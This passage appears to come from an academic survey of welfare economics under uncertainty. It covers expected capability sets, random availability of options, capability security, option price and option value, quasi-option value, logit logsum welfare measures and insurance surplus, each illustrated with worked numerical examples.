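The states may be opinions a person can't decide between, rather than future tastes. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* considers a person who leaves her options open whenever she is in doubt. Under standard conditions, even slight indecision makes her value flexibility just as Kreps's diner does. If her states are opinions of this kind, it would make little sense to ask how probable each one is. Dominance would still have a clear meaning, because one menu would dominate another if it were at least as good according to every opinion she takes seriously.

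Someone who accepts the person's own ranking doesn't need to separate probabilities from gains, because her choices between lotteries over menus already reveal expected indirect utility, up to a choice of scale and zero. The separation matters when a planner wants to depart from her ranking. Suppose he learns from the restaurant's records that people like her want steak only half the time, and he corrects her probabilities but not her gains. The correction affects the three diners differently, even though they all made the same choices between menus. The diner who expected to want steak on 90% of nights now values {steak} and {chicken} equally, at 0.5 each. The values don't change for the diner who already expected to want each equally often. For the diner who expected to want chicken on 90% of nights, the value of {steak} rises to 4.5 and the value of {chicken} falls to about 0.06.

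The planner therefore needs further evidence, such as the diner's later orders or her response to discounts. He could also ask her. *Beliefs about Choice Reversals* (Coutts and Toussaert, 2025) describes a planned experiment on effort that measures how uncertain people are about their own later choices, and whether this uncertainty predicts when they will widen or narrow their options. Most earlier studies asked only for a single prediction. Without any such evidence, the planner can still assume that a pound matters equally to her in every state, but the resulting probabilities depend on that assumption as well as on her choices.

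## Capability sets that change with the state of the world

When a factory closes or a river floods a road, people's tastes may stay the same while their options change. If a planner knows what a person wants, he can find the utility of her best remaining option in each state and average over the states, as he would if her tastes were uncertain. But if he does not know how citizens weigh functionings such as health and mobility against each other, he cannot tell which combination is best in any state, so he has no utilities to average.

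Fayard and colleagues propose averaging the sets that a policy might produce into a single set, which the planner can compare with the set from another policy.

### One set for each state

Each policy gives the citizen one capability set per state of the world, and each member of a set is a vector of scores, one for each dimension of welfare. The planner knows the probability of each state. He assumes only two things about the citizen, that the scores cover every dimension that matters to her choice and that she prefers higher scores. Fayard and colleagues think he should not try to steer her choice any further, because how people use their opportunities is up to them.

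One vector dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension. The dominated region of a set contains every vector that some member of the set dominates. If a set B lies inside the dominated region of a set A, everyone who prefers higher scores finds A at least as good as B. This is guaranteed dominance when every such preference is counted as possible. In that case, the dominated region of A is its effective opportunity set.

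Their main example has two dimensions, which we can call mobility and health, and two equally likely states. In state 1 the citizen can have (2, 7) or (3, 4), where the first number is her mobility and the second her health. In state 2 she can have (4, 3) or (7, 2).

The guaranteed region contains the vectors that the citizen can match in every state. She can match (3, 3) with (3, 4) in state 1 and with (4, 3) in state 2. Mobility never exceeds 3 in state 1, and health never exceeds 3 in state 2, so the guaranteed region extends only to (3, 3). The union over states contains the vectors that she can match in at least one state, including all four of the original vectors.

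### Two ways to average sets

To build the average set, the planner takes one vector from each state, averages them using the probabilities, and repeats this for every combination.

| Vector from state 1 | Averaged with (4, 3) from state 2 | Averaged with (7, 2) from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 7) | (3, 5) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| (3, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) | (5, 3) |

Neither state offers (4.5, 4.5) or anything that dominates it. Fayard and colleagues regard this as a defect, because a planner should not expect citizens to reach a life that is out of reach whatever happens. Nor should he expect less than they can reach in every state. They therefore require the dominated region of the mixed set, which they call the expected capability set and write E(A), to lie between two bounds:

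guaranteed region ⊆ dominated region of E(A) ⊆ union over states.

Their construction differs from the average set in two ways. The planner may use any vector in a state's dominated region, including vectors worse than those on offer. He may combine vectors only if they are ordered, meaning that for any two states, the vector from one dominates the vector from the other. He then averages them as before and discards any average that another dominates.

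The ordering condition rules out combining (2, 7) with (7, 2), since one has more health and the other more mobility. It rules out combining (2, 7) with (4, 3) for the same reason. But (4, 3) dominates (2, 3), so the planner can use (2, 3) in state 2 instead. Since (2, 7) dominates (2, 3), the two can be combined, and their average is (2, 5). The other members of the expected set arise in the same way.

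| Vector used in state 1 | Vector used in state 2 | Vector in the expected set |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 7) | (2, 3) | (2, 5) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 3) | (3, 3.5) |
| (3, 3) | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3) |
| (3, 2) | (7, 2) | (5, 2) |

The ordering condition guarantees the upper bound. If the vectors are ordered, one of them dominates the others and therefore their average, and the citizen can reach that vector in the state it belongs to. The lower bound holds because, in every state, the planner can use any vector in the guaranteed region. Equal vectors count as ordered, and their average is that same vector.

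The expected set also improves when a better state becomes more likely, whereas the average set may not. Suppose state 1 offers only (0, 1), while state 2 offers (0, 1) and (1, 0), so state 2 is at least as good for everyone. With equal probabilities, the average set contains (0.5, 0.5). If the probability of state 2 rises to 0.75, the average set contains (0.75, 0.25) instead. No option in it is then at least as good as (0.5, 0.5) on both scores, so the new set does not dominate the old one. The expected set goes from {(0, 1), (0.5, 0)} to {(0, 1), (0.75, 0)}, which is an improvement under any preference for higher scores. Fayard and colleagues prove that the expected set always improves when probability moves from one state to another whose set dominates the first state's set.

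This makes the calculation harder, because it needs two binary variables for every pair of states to record which state's vector dominates. Ten states require 90 of these variables, in addition to those that record which option the planner uses in each state.

### A citizen who chooses once she knows the state

One citizen values a vector by the average of its mobility and health scores. She chooses (2, 7) in state 1 and (7, 2) in state 2, each worth 4.5 to her, so her expected indirect utility is 4.5. For her and three other citizens, the table compares expected indirect utility with the value of the best vector in each mixed set. The last citizen values a vector by its lower score, perhaps because good health is of little use to her if she cannot leave the house.

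| Citizen | State 1 | State 2 | Expected indirect utility | Best in average set | Best in expected set | Best in guaranteed region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about health | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Weights health ¾, mobility ¼ | 5.75 | 3.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Weights both equally | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Goes by the weaker dimension | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |

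For the citizen with equal weights, the expected set falls short by one point. She plans to take (2, 7) in state 1 and (7, 2) in state 2, but the ordering condition forbids that combination. The best the planner can do is combine (2, 7) with (2, 3), as if she would accept a life worth 2.5 in state 2 when one worth 4.5 was available. This gives an average of 3.5 instead of the 4.5 from her own plan.

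The guaranteed region understates what she can get by more than the expected set does. She gets 4.5 in both states, so 4.5 is her worst-case value. The guaranteed region allows her only 3 because it includes only vectors she can match in both states, whereas she secures 4.5 by choosing a different vector in each. Even the expected set, which is meant to be an average, puts her below her worst case.

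The average set gives the right answer for the first three citizens because each of them values a vector by a weighted sum of its scores. Such a citizen can find the best average of two vectors by picking the best vector in each state and then averaging, which is what she does when she waits to learn the state. For her, the best value in a weighted mix of sets equals the weighted average of their best values. *Capabilities and Equality of Health II* (Keiding 2007) uses this identity to study people who do not yet know what weights they will put on different functionings.

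Keiding also proves which rankings of capability sets expected best values of this kind can generate. The ranking must be complete and continuous, and it must place a set above any other that lies strictly inside its region. If a person is indifferent between two sets, and between two others, she must also be indifferent between a mix of one set from each pair and the same mix of the remaining two. Keiding is comfortable with the other conditions but finds this last one less intuitive.

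The citizen who goes by her weaker dimension violates independence. She is indifferent between (2, 7) and (2, 2), and between (7, 2) and (2, 2), but she prefers an equal mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2), which is (4.5, 4.5), to (2, 2). The average set therefore gives a value of 4.5 for her, when she will get 3 in either state. The expected set gives the correct figure here, but not always. If state 1 offered only (10, 7) and state 2 only (2, 5), both mixed sets would contain just (6, 6). She would value that at 6, while her actual average would be 4.5.

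These errors can change a decision. Suppose another policy offers every citizen (4, 4) for certain. The citizen who weights the dimensions equally should prefer the uncertain policy, which is worth 4.5 to her, while the citizen who judges by her weaker dimension should prefer the certain one. A planner would choose the uncertain policy for both citizens if she valued the average set, and the certain policy for both if she valued the expected set.

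### What the objection to the average set assumes

Fayard and colleagues base their upper bound on monotonicity, which implies that the union over states is at least as good for a citizen as the set in any one state. They infer that the union should also be at least as good as the expected set.

Monotonicity alone does not exclude the average set. The citizen with equal weights values both the union and the average set at 4.5. More generally, nobody who values vectors by a weighted sum can find the average set better than the union, because an average of several vectors never scores higher than the best of them. The objection needs a stronger requirement, that each vector in the average set lie below some single vector in the union. This requirement follows if citizens may have any preference for higher scores, including a preference for balance, and if the planner treats the average set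 as one from which they could actually choose. A citizen who judges each vector by its lower score would then choose (4.5, 4.5) over anything in the union.

It is doubtful that the planner should treat the mixed set this way. Fayard and colleagues give an example of a policy that leads to 8, 3, 4 or 5.5 in four states. If the states are equally likely, they accept the average of 5.125, though no state produces it, because one state yields 8. With one dimension, the average never exceeds the best outcome, but with two, there may be no state that offers at least as much in both dimensions. If an average had to forecast the life someone will lead, both 5.125 and (4.5, 4.5) would fail. Neither is a problem if the average only summarises her prospects and the planner knows what kind of citizen the summary suits.

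He can also avoid mixing sets by valuing each state's set and then averaging the numbers. This doesn't require knowing which vector the citizen will choose if he uses the measure in Fayard and colleagues' later work on freedom of choice, which adds up the value of every vector in the dominated region. If the value of a vector is the sum of its scores and φ leaves it unchanged, the set in each state scores 81, so the average is also 81. The average set scores about 110, which is more freedom than either state provides, and the expected set scores about 73, which is less. The objection to the average set has some force here, since the measure rewards variety and the average set contains variety that no citizen will face, but the expected set understates the freedom in both states.

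An example with two farmers shows the effect of the ordering condition. Alice has all the terraces, which suit wine, and Bob has all the valley land, which suits rice. The weather is rainy with probability 0.25, sunny with probability 0.25, and otherwise normal. Fayard and colleagues compare this allocation with a policy that gives each farmer half of both kinds of land. Most of the new expected sets lie above the old ones, so they conclude that both farmers benefit overall.

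Yet the region can grow the same combinations of crops as before in any weather. Fayard and colleagues use the average set for this comparison, because they recommend it for combining the sets of different people in one state. If the two farmers sell everything at the same prices, their best possible incomes in any given weather add up to the same total under both policies, so whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. They can both gain if they value the crops differently, or if each needs some rice and some wine and cannot trade. The planner has to check whether either condition holds before calling the policy an improvement for both.

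### Options that may not last until the choice

The framework requires a full list of what is available in every state, but people often know only how likely each option is to be available. Lahiri (2025), in *Numerical Representation of Preferences over Random Availability Functions*, gives the example of restaurants in Ahmedabad, where a diner often finds that the kitchen has not made her favourite dish that day. A random availability function assigns each dish the probability that it will be available. Lahiri proves that a complete ranking of such menus has a numerical measure if it is continuous in a weak sense and if raising every probability improves the menu. The measure is the probability t for which the diner is indifferent between the restaurant and one where every dish is available with probability t.

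Lahiri's example of a measure multiplies each dish's payoff by the probability that it is available and takes the largest product. This suits a diner who chooses one dish beforehand and goes hungry if it is unavailable, but the resulting value is too low for anyone who can choose something else. *Lexicographic Preferences over Random Availability Functions* gives an example with two sums of money in which the formula's recommendation looks wrong.

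| Prospect | Chance that $40 is available | Chance that $10 is available | Largest product | Expected best, if the two are independent | Expected best, if never both available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | $8 | $14.40 | $16 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | $9 | $12.10 | $13 |

B is better if the sets are ranked by their largest product of value and probability, because $10 with probability 0.9 gives $9. *Lexicographic Preferences over Random Availability Functions* (2025) suggests that someone who chose B might regret giving up the better chance of $40. It proposes comparing the probabilities of the best alternative first and using the others only to break ties, which favours A.

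But we can explain why A is better without appealing to regret. A person who takes the larger sum when it is available and the smaller one otherwise gets at least $14 on average from A and at most $13 from B, no matter how the availability of the two sums is correlated. The formula went wrong because it made her commit too early. The lexicographic rule would rank a 0.21 chance of $40, with nothing to fall back on, above A, although that chance is worth only $8.40 on average.

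In other cases, it matters how the availability of one option is related to that of another. Suppose a commuter only wants to get to work, which is worth 1 to her. The train runs on 90% of days, the tram on 85%, and she can cycle on 80%. If these are independent, train and tram together get her there on 98.5% of days, and train and bicycle on 98%. But suppose the train and tram depend on the same power supply, so that the tram stops whenever the train does. Each still runs as often as before, but together they get her to work on only 90% of days, the same as the train alone.

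*Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice* (Barberà and Grodal 2003) allows any such relationship. A person first picks a set, knowing that some of its options may not survive until she makes her final choice. She attaches a probability to the survival of each subset and ranks sets by the expected utility of the best surviving option. Barberà and Grodal prove that this account can explain any complete ranking that respects set inclusion. They describe the result as essentially the same as Kreps's, with uncertain survival in place of uncertain tastes.

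We can't infer anything about a person's utilities from their ranking of opportunity sets unless we restrict the survival probabilities, meaning the probabilities that options will remain available. A commuter who prefers a set with only the train to one with only the tram may find the train more pleasant or just more reliable. The difference matters to a transport authority deciding whether to make the tram more pleasant with new seats or more reliable with a second power line.

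Barberà and Grodal therefore ask what follows if options survive independently of one another. Far fewer rankings then fit, and it becomes possible to infer something about what the person likes. One consequence is easy to derive. If she prefers x to y, and they survive with probabilities p_x and p_y, the pair is worth

p_x × u(x) + (1 − p_x) × p_y × u(y).

If x is her favourite of three options and the options survive independently, she needs another option only when x has not survived, which has probability 1 − p_x whichever other option she has. So adding x to two sets that each contain one of the other options cannot reverse their order. In the power-cut example, the tram alone is better than the bicycle alone, but the bicycle is the better addition once she has the train. An observer who saw this reversal could conclude that the train is not her favourite or that the options do not survive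 independently. Here they do not, because the train and the tram share a power supply.

Independence is often implausible for capabilities, because many of them depend on others. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) describes a capability as a function that takes a person from one state of the world to another, such as a bus ride that takes her from home to the town centre. She can chain capabilities, taking the bus to the centre and then a train to a hospital. The value of her capabilities is the value of the best world she can reach from where she is now, so a new bus line can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to someone who starts elsewhere. Losing the bus therefore removes every journey that begins with it. A person with thirty destinations may have far less security than one would expect from that number if all thirty depend on one road.

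### Losing an option one would not have taken

Colleen Murphy, a philosopher, and Paolo Gardoni, an engineer, define risk as the probability that a hazard, such as an earthquake or flood, will reduce people's capabilities. In *Assessing capability instead of achieved functionings in risk analysis* (2010), they argue that looking only at what people do after a disaster is not enough to assess the damage. Suppose someone can travel to work by routes A, B and C, and takes A. If a hazard destroys C, she loses an option but still takes A, so a survey of how people travel would show no change. If rebuilding adds a route D that she never uses, the survey would miss that too.

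They accept that the survey is good enough for basic needs just after a disaster. Nearly everyone who can find shelter does, so people without shelter must lack the opportunity. Opportunities are harder to infer in the months and years afterwards, because people differ in what they want when it comes to less basic things.

Murphy and Gardoni also point out that closing C would put more traffic on A. That makes it easier to count the loss of C as damage, but the reason is that the commuter's own route has become worse, which a survey of journey times would detect. If A were empty, the loss of C would have to count as damage for one of the usual reasons for valuing an untaken option, either that she might need it tomorrow or that the choice matters to her in itself.

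They propose estimating what a person could do from the range of things that people in similar circumstances actually do. If her neighbours use all three routes, she probably could as well. This works only if the neighbours' circumstances are similar, since a neighbour may cycle because she is fitter than the person being assessed. *A Reliability-Based Capability Approach* (2018) extends the method with statistical models that predict each functioning after a hazard from things that are easy to measure or forecast.

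Their test of whether a risk is acceptable uses the probabilities of outcomes but does not average over them. A risk is acceptable if the chance that capabilities will fall below a chosen threshold is small enough. If capabilities are likely to fall below it, the risk may still be tolerable, provided the fall is temporary and reversible and the chance of dropping below an absolute minimum is small.

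Suppose flood defence X leaves residents with a capability set worth 10 with probability 95% and 2 with probability 5%, while defence Y guarantees them 7. X has the higher average, 9.6. But if the threshold is 5 and the permitted chance of falling below it is 1%, only Y is acceptable. Y also has the higher worst-case value, 7 against 2. If the chance of the lower value under X fell to 0.5%, X would pass the threshold test, but its worst-case value would still be 2. Someone has to choose the threshold and the permitted chance, and small changes in either can reverse a decision. The threshold test also ignores gains above the threshold, so it would not distinguish Y from a defence that guaranteed 9.

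### Secure functionings

In all these approaches, a risk matters because of what happens if it comes about. Wolff and de-Shalit, in *On Fertile Functionings*, hold that a person can be worse off for being at risk even if nothing bad ever happens. People want to reach a certain level of functioning, to be able to keep it, and to be free of the worry that comes with constant risk. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, endorsed the idea with qualifications and renamed it capability security. In *Disadvantage* (2007), which draws on interviews as well as philosophy, Wolff and de-Shalit had described what people should have as "genuine opportunity for secure functioning".

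Keeping a functioning over many years is much harder than having it at one moment. Suppose someone can hold a job only with the help of a home carer, who is available in any given year with probability 0.9. Robeyns would call the capability fairly robust. But if the years are independent, the chance of ten years without interruption is only about 0.35. A single lost year could end a career, so averaging over separate years understates the damage.

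A different difficulty is that worry about losing an option can harm a person even if she keeps it. One tenant has a flat worth 6 to her and a lease that nobody can end. Another has a flat worth 10, but her landlord will sell it with probability 0.4, which would leave her with nothing. Both have an expected indirect utility of 6. If the landlord does not sell, the second tenant does better by realised value, 10 to 6, yet she may have slept badly all year and put off finding a school for her children. If the worry lowers her utility by 1 whether or not he sells, her expected value is 5.

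A state-by-state evaluation does not easily capture the harm of the second tenant's insecure lease. Expected indirect utility and guaranteed dominance both value a set in each state by the options available in that state alone. In the state where the landlord keeps the flat, she has everything she would have had with a secure lease. Her life is still worse because she could have been evicted in another state. One can include this harm by describing her outcome as living in the flat while fearing eviction, much as Sen distinguishes fasting from starving. That description leaves open how much the fear harms her, which has to be learned by asking people or watching what they do.

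Each of the two reasons for security can also apply without the other. A tenant who does not know that her landlord plans to sell does not worry, but she still cannot count on keeping her home. If worry were the only harm, the landlord could protect her by hiding his plans. A tenant who greatly overestimates the risk worries even though she is in little danger, and she needs reassurance more than a new lease.

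The word "opportunity" matters in Wolff and de-Shalit's formula. Someone who leaves a permanent post to start a business has an insecure income but could have kept a secure one. Someone who is offered only casual jobs has no such option, even if she earns the same. On this view, an evaluator should ask whether a person's set contains a way of life she can rely on, and leave it to her whether to choose it.

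A government can make options more secure in several ways. Wolff, writing about disability, traces a person's opportunities to her abilities, her money and property, and the social and material structure around her. The second tenant would be safer with savings for a deposit or with a law that restricted evictions. But such a law might lead some landlords to stop letting, leaving her fewer flats to choose from. Suppose the remaining secure flats were worth 5.5 to her. She would be worse off by expected indirect utility, which was 6 before the law, but better off if her worry is counted, since that lowers the earlier value to 5.

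## Option price, expected surplus and the logsum

A government that restricts evictions or keeps a rural hospital open has to weigh what people gain against what the policy costs. Cost–benefit analysis, the usual method, expresses both in money. For something people buy, the standard measure of the gain is consumer surplus, the most a person would pay minus what she actually pays. Someone who would pay £12 to enter a park that charges £2 has a surplus of £10. A person who never visits has no surplus, but she may still want the park to stay open.

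### People who may never visit

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that economists should take this wish seriously. He considered services that people use rarely and unpredictably and that are costly or impossible to restore after they close, such as national parks, hospitals and urban transit. Suppose a park's owner cannot cover his costs from entrance fees and plans to fell the trees. Many people who might visit one day would pay something now to stop him, but he has no way to charge them for the possibility of visiting. Weisbrod called this willingness to pay option demand, and concluded that the government may do well to subsidise such services or run them itself.

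His title refers to an odd feature of these goods. A hospital bed, for example, can serve only one patient a night, but it protects everyone in town who might need it.

Zeckhauser objected in *Resource allocation with probabilistic individual preferences*. Suppose the owner could charge each visitor the most she would pay. Visitors would gain nothing from the visit, so they would pay nothing beforehand to keep the park open. The owner's fees would capture the park's whole value, and option demand would be no reason for a subsidy. Real parks charge most visitors the same price, so many visitors keep some surplus. But an analyst can estimate that surplus and multiply it by the chance of a visit. Economists went on to argue about whether option demand has any value beyond this expected surplus.

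### A service with a one-in-ten chance of use

Suppose a woman has wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility, so an extra pound matters less to her the more she has. There is a 10% chance that she will need a certain hospital service next year. If she needs it and the town does not have it, she will suffer a loss equivalent to 50. If she doesn't need it, it is worth nothing to her.

The expected surplus is the average, over states, of what the service is worth to her once she knows the state. Here it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.

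The option price is the largest sum she would pay in every state, before the state is known, to have the service available. If she pays R, she has 100 − R whether or not she falls ill. Without the service she has 100 with probability 0.9 and the equivalent of 50 with probability 0.1. R therefore solves

ln(100 − R) = 0.9 × ln 100 + 0.1 × ln 50,

which gives about 6.70.

The most she could pay in every state without being worse off in any of them is 0, because if she stays healthy, any payment leaves her poorer and the hospital gives her nothing in return. Guaranteed dominance therefore never favours an equal tax for a service that some people will turn out not to need. It does allow a charge on use. She could pay up to 50 when she falls ill and be no worse off in either state than without the hospital, but at a charge of 50 the hospital would not protect her from the loss at all.

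The option value is the difference between option price and expected surplus, here 1.70. The name is misleading, because the option itself is worth 6.70 to her. The 1.70 is what she would pay, beyond the average benefit, to avoid the risk.

### Whether option value can be negative

In 1971 Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman argued that option value is positive for anyone who dislikes risk. If option value were always positive, a project whose expected surplus exceeded its cost would also pass a test based on option price, and analysts could show this using surplus estimated from the visits people make.

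Schmalensee (1972), in *Option demand and consumer's surplus*, showed that option value can be positive, negative or zero, depending on a person's preferences and circumstances. Bishop (1982), in *Option value*, reached the same conclusion for people who are risk-averse. The woman with wealth of 100 shows why. Suppose the town is considering a park instead of a hospital. There is a 10% chance that she will want to visit it, in which case the visit would be as good for her as an extra 50. Otherwise it is worth nothing to her. The option price now solves

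0.9 × ln(100 − R) + 0.1 × ln(150 − R) = ln 100,

and comes to about 4.11, which is less than the expected surplus.

| | Hospital service | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Position without it (90% state, 10% state) | 100, 50 | 100, 100 |
| Position with it, before paying | 100, 100 | 100, 150 |
| Expected surplus | 5 | 5 |
| Option price | 6.70 | 4.11 |
| Option value | 1.70 | −0.89 |
| Largest equal payment that leaves her no worse off in any state | 0 | 0 |

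The hospital removes a risk, but paying for the park in advance creates one, because she will probably lose her money but may gain a great deal. Someone who dislikes risk values that gamble at less than its average payoff.

Schmalensee also found that option value is zero if people can trade claims on every future state at fair odds. In the hospital example, the woman could then pay 5 to insure against the loss of 50. She would have 95 in either state without the hospital, so she would pay only 5 for the hospital. Such insurance is sold for some illnesses, but not for changes in what people want, such as a wish to see a geyser.

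### Which sum to set against the cost

Cost–benefit analysis tests whether those who gain from a project could compensate those who lose and still be better off. Graham (1977), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis Under Uncertainty*, worked out how to apply this test to risky projects and how the answer depends on markets for risk. In a 1984 reply to criticism from Robert Mendelsohn and William Strang, Graham stressed the difference between risks people face together and risks they face separately.

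A dam is worth more to farmers in a dry year than in a wet one, and a dry year is dry for all of them. If the farmers are alike and the cost of the dam is certain, its benefit is the sum of their option prices, because they must raise the same total in wet and dry years and cannot insure one another.

People's wishes to visit a park are more nearly independent. If each of a town's 10,000 residents has a 10% chance of wanting to go in a given year, about 1,000 will want to. The town can then charge visitors and non-visitors different amounts and still know fairly well what it will collect. Graham therefore looks for the payments with the largest average that leave each person as well off beforehand as she would be without the project. He calls these payments the fair bet point. For the park, each visitor pays 50 and everyone else pays nothing, an average of 5. For the hospital, everyone pays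 6.70, because an equal payment already leaves people with the same wealth in both states.

Suppose the park costs 4.50 per resident. Nobody would agree in advance to an equal tax of 4.50, since the option price is only 4.11. An entrance charge of 45 would raise the money and leave each visitor 5 better off and everyone else as they were, so it passes even the test of guaranteed dominance. The charge would not work if the whole town wanted the park in the same one summer out of ten, unless the town could borrow against that summer's revenue or save from it.

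The hospital is an example of the opposite mistake. If the hospital costs 6 per resident, an analyst who compares the cost with the expected surplus of 5 will reject it, although every resident would vote for the tax beforehand. At the end of the year, about nine in ten residents will have paid 6 for a service they did not use, and by realised value they would have been better off without it.

Mendelsohn and Strang doubted that a government could collect payments that depend on the state of the world. Graham replied that governments do so constantly. Yellowstone National Park can draw on both taxes and visitor charges, so people pay more when they visit. A dam can draw on taxes and water charges, so farmers pay more in dry years. He also found it hard to imagine a tax that takes the same amount from a person whatever happens to her income, property or petrol use. This is a good reply to the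 practical objection, but charges deter some people who would have gained from a visit, so a government usually cannot collect the full amount.

According to *Option Price and Option Value*, a chapter of a cost–benefit textbook, economists now generally regard option price as the correct measure under uncertainty, but analysts almost always use expected surplus, the average of surpluses over the possible outcomes. Measuring option price usually requires surveys. Option value, the difference between the two measures, can be positive or negative, so expected surplus is not a safe lower estimate of option price. An analyst can still guess the direction of the error by asking whether the project mainly protects people from losses, as a hospital does, or mainly offers them occasional pleasures.

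### Waiting for information

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described another value, now called quasi-option value. It arises when someone cannot undo a decision but would learn something relevant by waiting.

Suppose a town owns a wooded valley. Clearing it for houses would be worth 10. Keeping it would be worth 14 if a rare plant there turns out to have a medical use and 4 if not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the town has to decide now, it will clear the valley, because keeping it is worth only 9 on average. But botanists will know about the plant in a year. By waiting, the town can keep the valley if the plant is useful and clear it otherwise, for an average of 12. Even if the delay costs 1, waiting is worth 11, so the town should still wait.

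If the botanists had not been working on the plant, the town's best choice after waiting would have been to clear the valley a year late, which is worth 9. The quasi-option value is the gain from learning before deciding, which is 11 − 9 = 2.

Quasi-option value does not depend on disliking risk, since the town in this example decides by the average outcome. The woman with the hospital pays extra to remove a risk, and nothing she learns changes what she would do, whereas the town's gain resembles that of the diner who learns her appetite before she orders. The town's gain is never negative, because the town can ignore the botanists. It is zero if their findings could not change the decision, as when the valley would be worth at most 9 even with a useful plant, or if the town can learn what the valley contains only by digging it up.

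An analyst who compares clearing the valley now with keeping it forever has to allow for quasi-option value separately. If she compares clearing it now with the best plan that begins by waiting, the comparison already includes quasi-option value.

### The logsum

Transport planners more often have to value a whole set of options, such as the ways of getting to work, than a single option such as a park or valley, and they can observe the choices of thousands of people. They use discrete-choice models, in which each person picks exactly one option. The utility of option j is v_j + e_j, where v_j depends on things the analyst can measure, such as fares and journey times, and e_j covers everything else and varies between people and from day to day.

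The most common model, the logit, assumes that the unseen terms e_j are independent and all follow the same distribution, one that leads to simple formulas. The probability that a person chooses option j is

P_j = exp(v_j) / Σ exp(v_i),

and the average utility of her best option is

L = ln Σ exp(v_i),

plus a constant that is the same for every set. Both sums run over all the options in the set. L is called the logsum. It is an expected indirect utility in which each combination of unseen terms is a state.

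Small and Rosen (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, showed how to use discrete choice models, including the logit, to measure the effect of government programmes on consumers. Dividing a change in the logsum by the marginal utility of income, the utility of one more pound, converts it into money.

The formula gives a simple value for any option. Suppose the planner removes option k. The options that remain had a combined probability of 1 − P_k, so their exponentials add up to (1 − P_k) times the original sum. The new logsum is therefore

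ln[(1 − P_k) × Σ exp(v_i)] = L + ln(1 − P_k),

and the loss is −ln(1 − P_k). The planner needs to know only how often people choose the option and how much a pound matters to them.

In the table's example, commuters choose between a train, a bus and a ferry, and an extra pound adds 0.5 to utility.

| Option removed | Share of trips | Loss in utility | Loss in money per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 60% | 0.916 | £1.83 |
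| Bus | 39% | 0.494 | £0.99 |
| Ferry | 1% | 0.010 | £0.02 |

For small probabilities, −ln(1 − P) is almost equal to P, so an option that people use 1% of the time is worth about a hundredth of a unit of utility per trip. In a city with 200,000 trips a day, the ferry would still be worth about £4,000 a day.

### What the logit assumes about rare options

The expected loss from removing an option is the probability that a person would choose it, multiplied by how much better it is, on average, than her next choice when she does. For any rarely used option, the logit sets this average advantage at about one unit. If 1% of trips are by ferry and 1% are by ambulance, a model that includes both will give them the same value, although ambulance passengers would probably accept much more than £2 of inconvenience to keep theirs. The equal values come from the assumed distribution of the unobserved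 terms, not from anything the planner observed.

A share of 1% could also mean that every commuter takes the ferry once in a hundred trips, or that one commuter in a hundred takes it every day. The average loss is 2p in both cases, but in the second a few people lose about £2 on every trip and the rest lose nothing.

Duplicate options are also a problem. If a set contains n options with the same v, its logsum is v + ln n, so sets of equally good options rank by number, as they do under the counting rule. Suppose a commuter can travel only by red bus, and the company paints half of its buses blue. If the planner enters red and blue buses as separate options with the same v, the logsum rises by ln 2 (about 0.69), worth £1.39 a trip. Planners can avoid this with models such as the probit, which allow the unobserved terms of similar options to be correlated, so that a second colour need not add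 anything.

Finally, the formula assumes that a pound is worth the same to a person in every state and at every level of income. She is then indifferent to financial risk, so her option price equals her expected surplus and option value is zero. Without this assumption, there are at least three ways to measure her loss from a change: the average of the compensation she needs in each state, the single payment that restores her average utility, and the payment that makes her as likely to gain as to lose. The first corresponds to expected surplus and the second to option price, so the question that divided economists over parks also arises for bus routes. For the ferry, the third measure is zero, because she does not miss it on 99 trips out of 100.

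More recent work makes fewer assumptions. Bhattacharya (2018), in *Empirical welfare analysis for discrete choice*, shows how to find the distribution of people's losses without restricting how their tastes differ or how income affects their choices. His methods cover several changes, including adding or removing an option. He measures welfare by compensation because, when several prices change, the traditional area under the demand curves can depend on the order in which the changes are assumed to occur.

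Suppose the ferry fare rises by £5 and everyone receives £5 more income. Ferry passengers have as much left after paying the fare as before, while anyone who switches to another option has £5 more. People who still take the ferry would therefore need more than £5 to make up for losing it, and their share of the population is the share who would lose more than £5. Repeating this for every sum of money and adding up the shares gives the average loss. If the logit is correct, the average loss is again −ln(1 − P) divided by the marginal utility of income.

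If the ferry takes patients to an island clinic, and each would pay up to £200 more, the average loss is £2 per trip instead of 2p. Finding this out requires data on how people behave when the ferry costs £200 more than it does now. Such data rarely exist, especially for options that few people use. The logit replaces the missing data with an assumption, while Bhattacharya's approach shows which observations are missing.

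### Insurance and what people already know

Few people expect to use most of the insurance they buy, and economists can observe what they pay for it. In *Empirical analyses of selection and welfare in insurance markets*, Einav and Finkelstein (2023) survey applications of their method, which uses changes in the price of cover to estimate how much people would pay for it and how much it costs to insure them. The difference between the two is the market surplus.

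Hendren (2021), in *Measuring Ex Ante Welfare in Insurance Markets*, pointed out that the surplus depends on what people know when they choose. In his example, each person has $30 and will lose between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely. With a common level of risk aversion, a person would pay $5.50 for full cover before learning anything about her own loss. Cover costs the insurer $5 on average, so the surplus is $0.50.

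If people learn their losses before they can buy cover, someone who is going to lose $8 will pay up to $8, and someone who is going to lose nothing will pay nothing. The average is $5, the same as the cost, so the surplus is zero. The market also collapses, because at any price below $10 the buyers' average loss exceeds the price. At $5, for example, only people with losses above $5 buy cover, and they cost the insurer $7.50 on average. An economist who measured demand at this point would find that the collapse made nobody worse off, although everyone would have paid to prevent it before learning their losses.

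In the terms used for parks and hospitals, $5.50 is an option price and $5 is an expected surplus. Hendren contributes a way to estimate the option price when one can observe only the demand of people who already know something about their risk.

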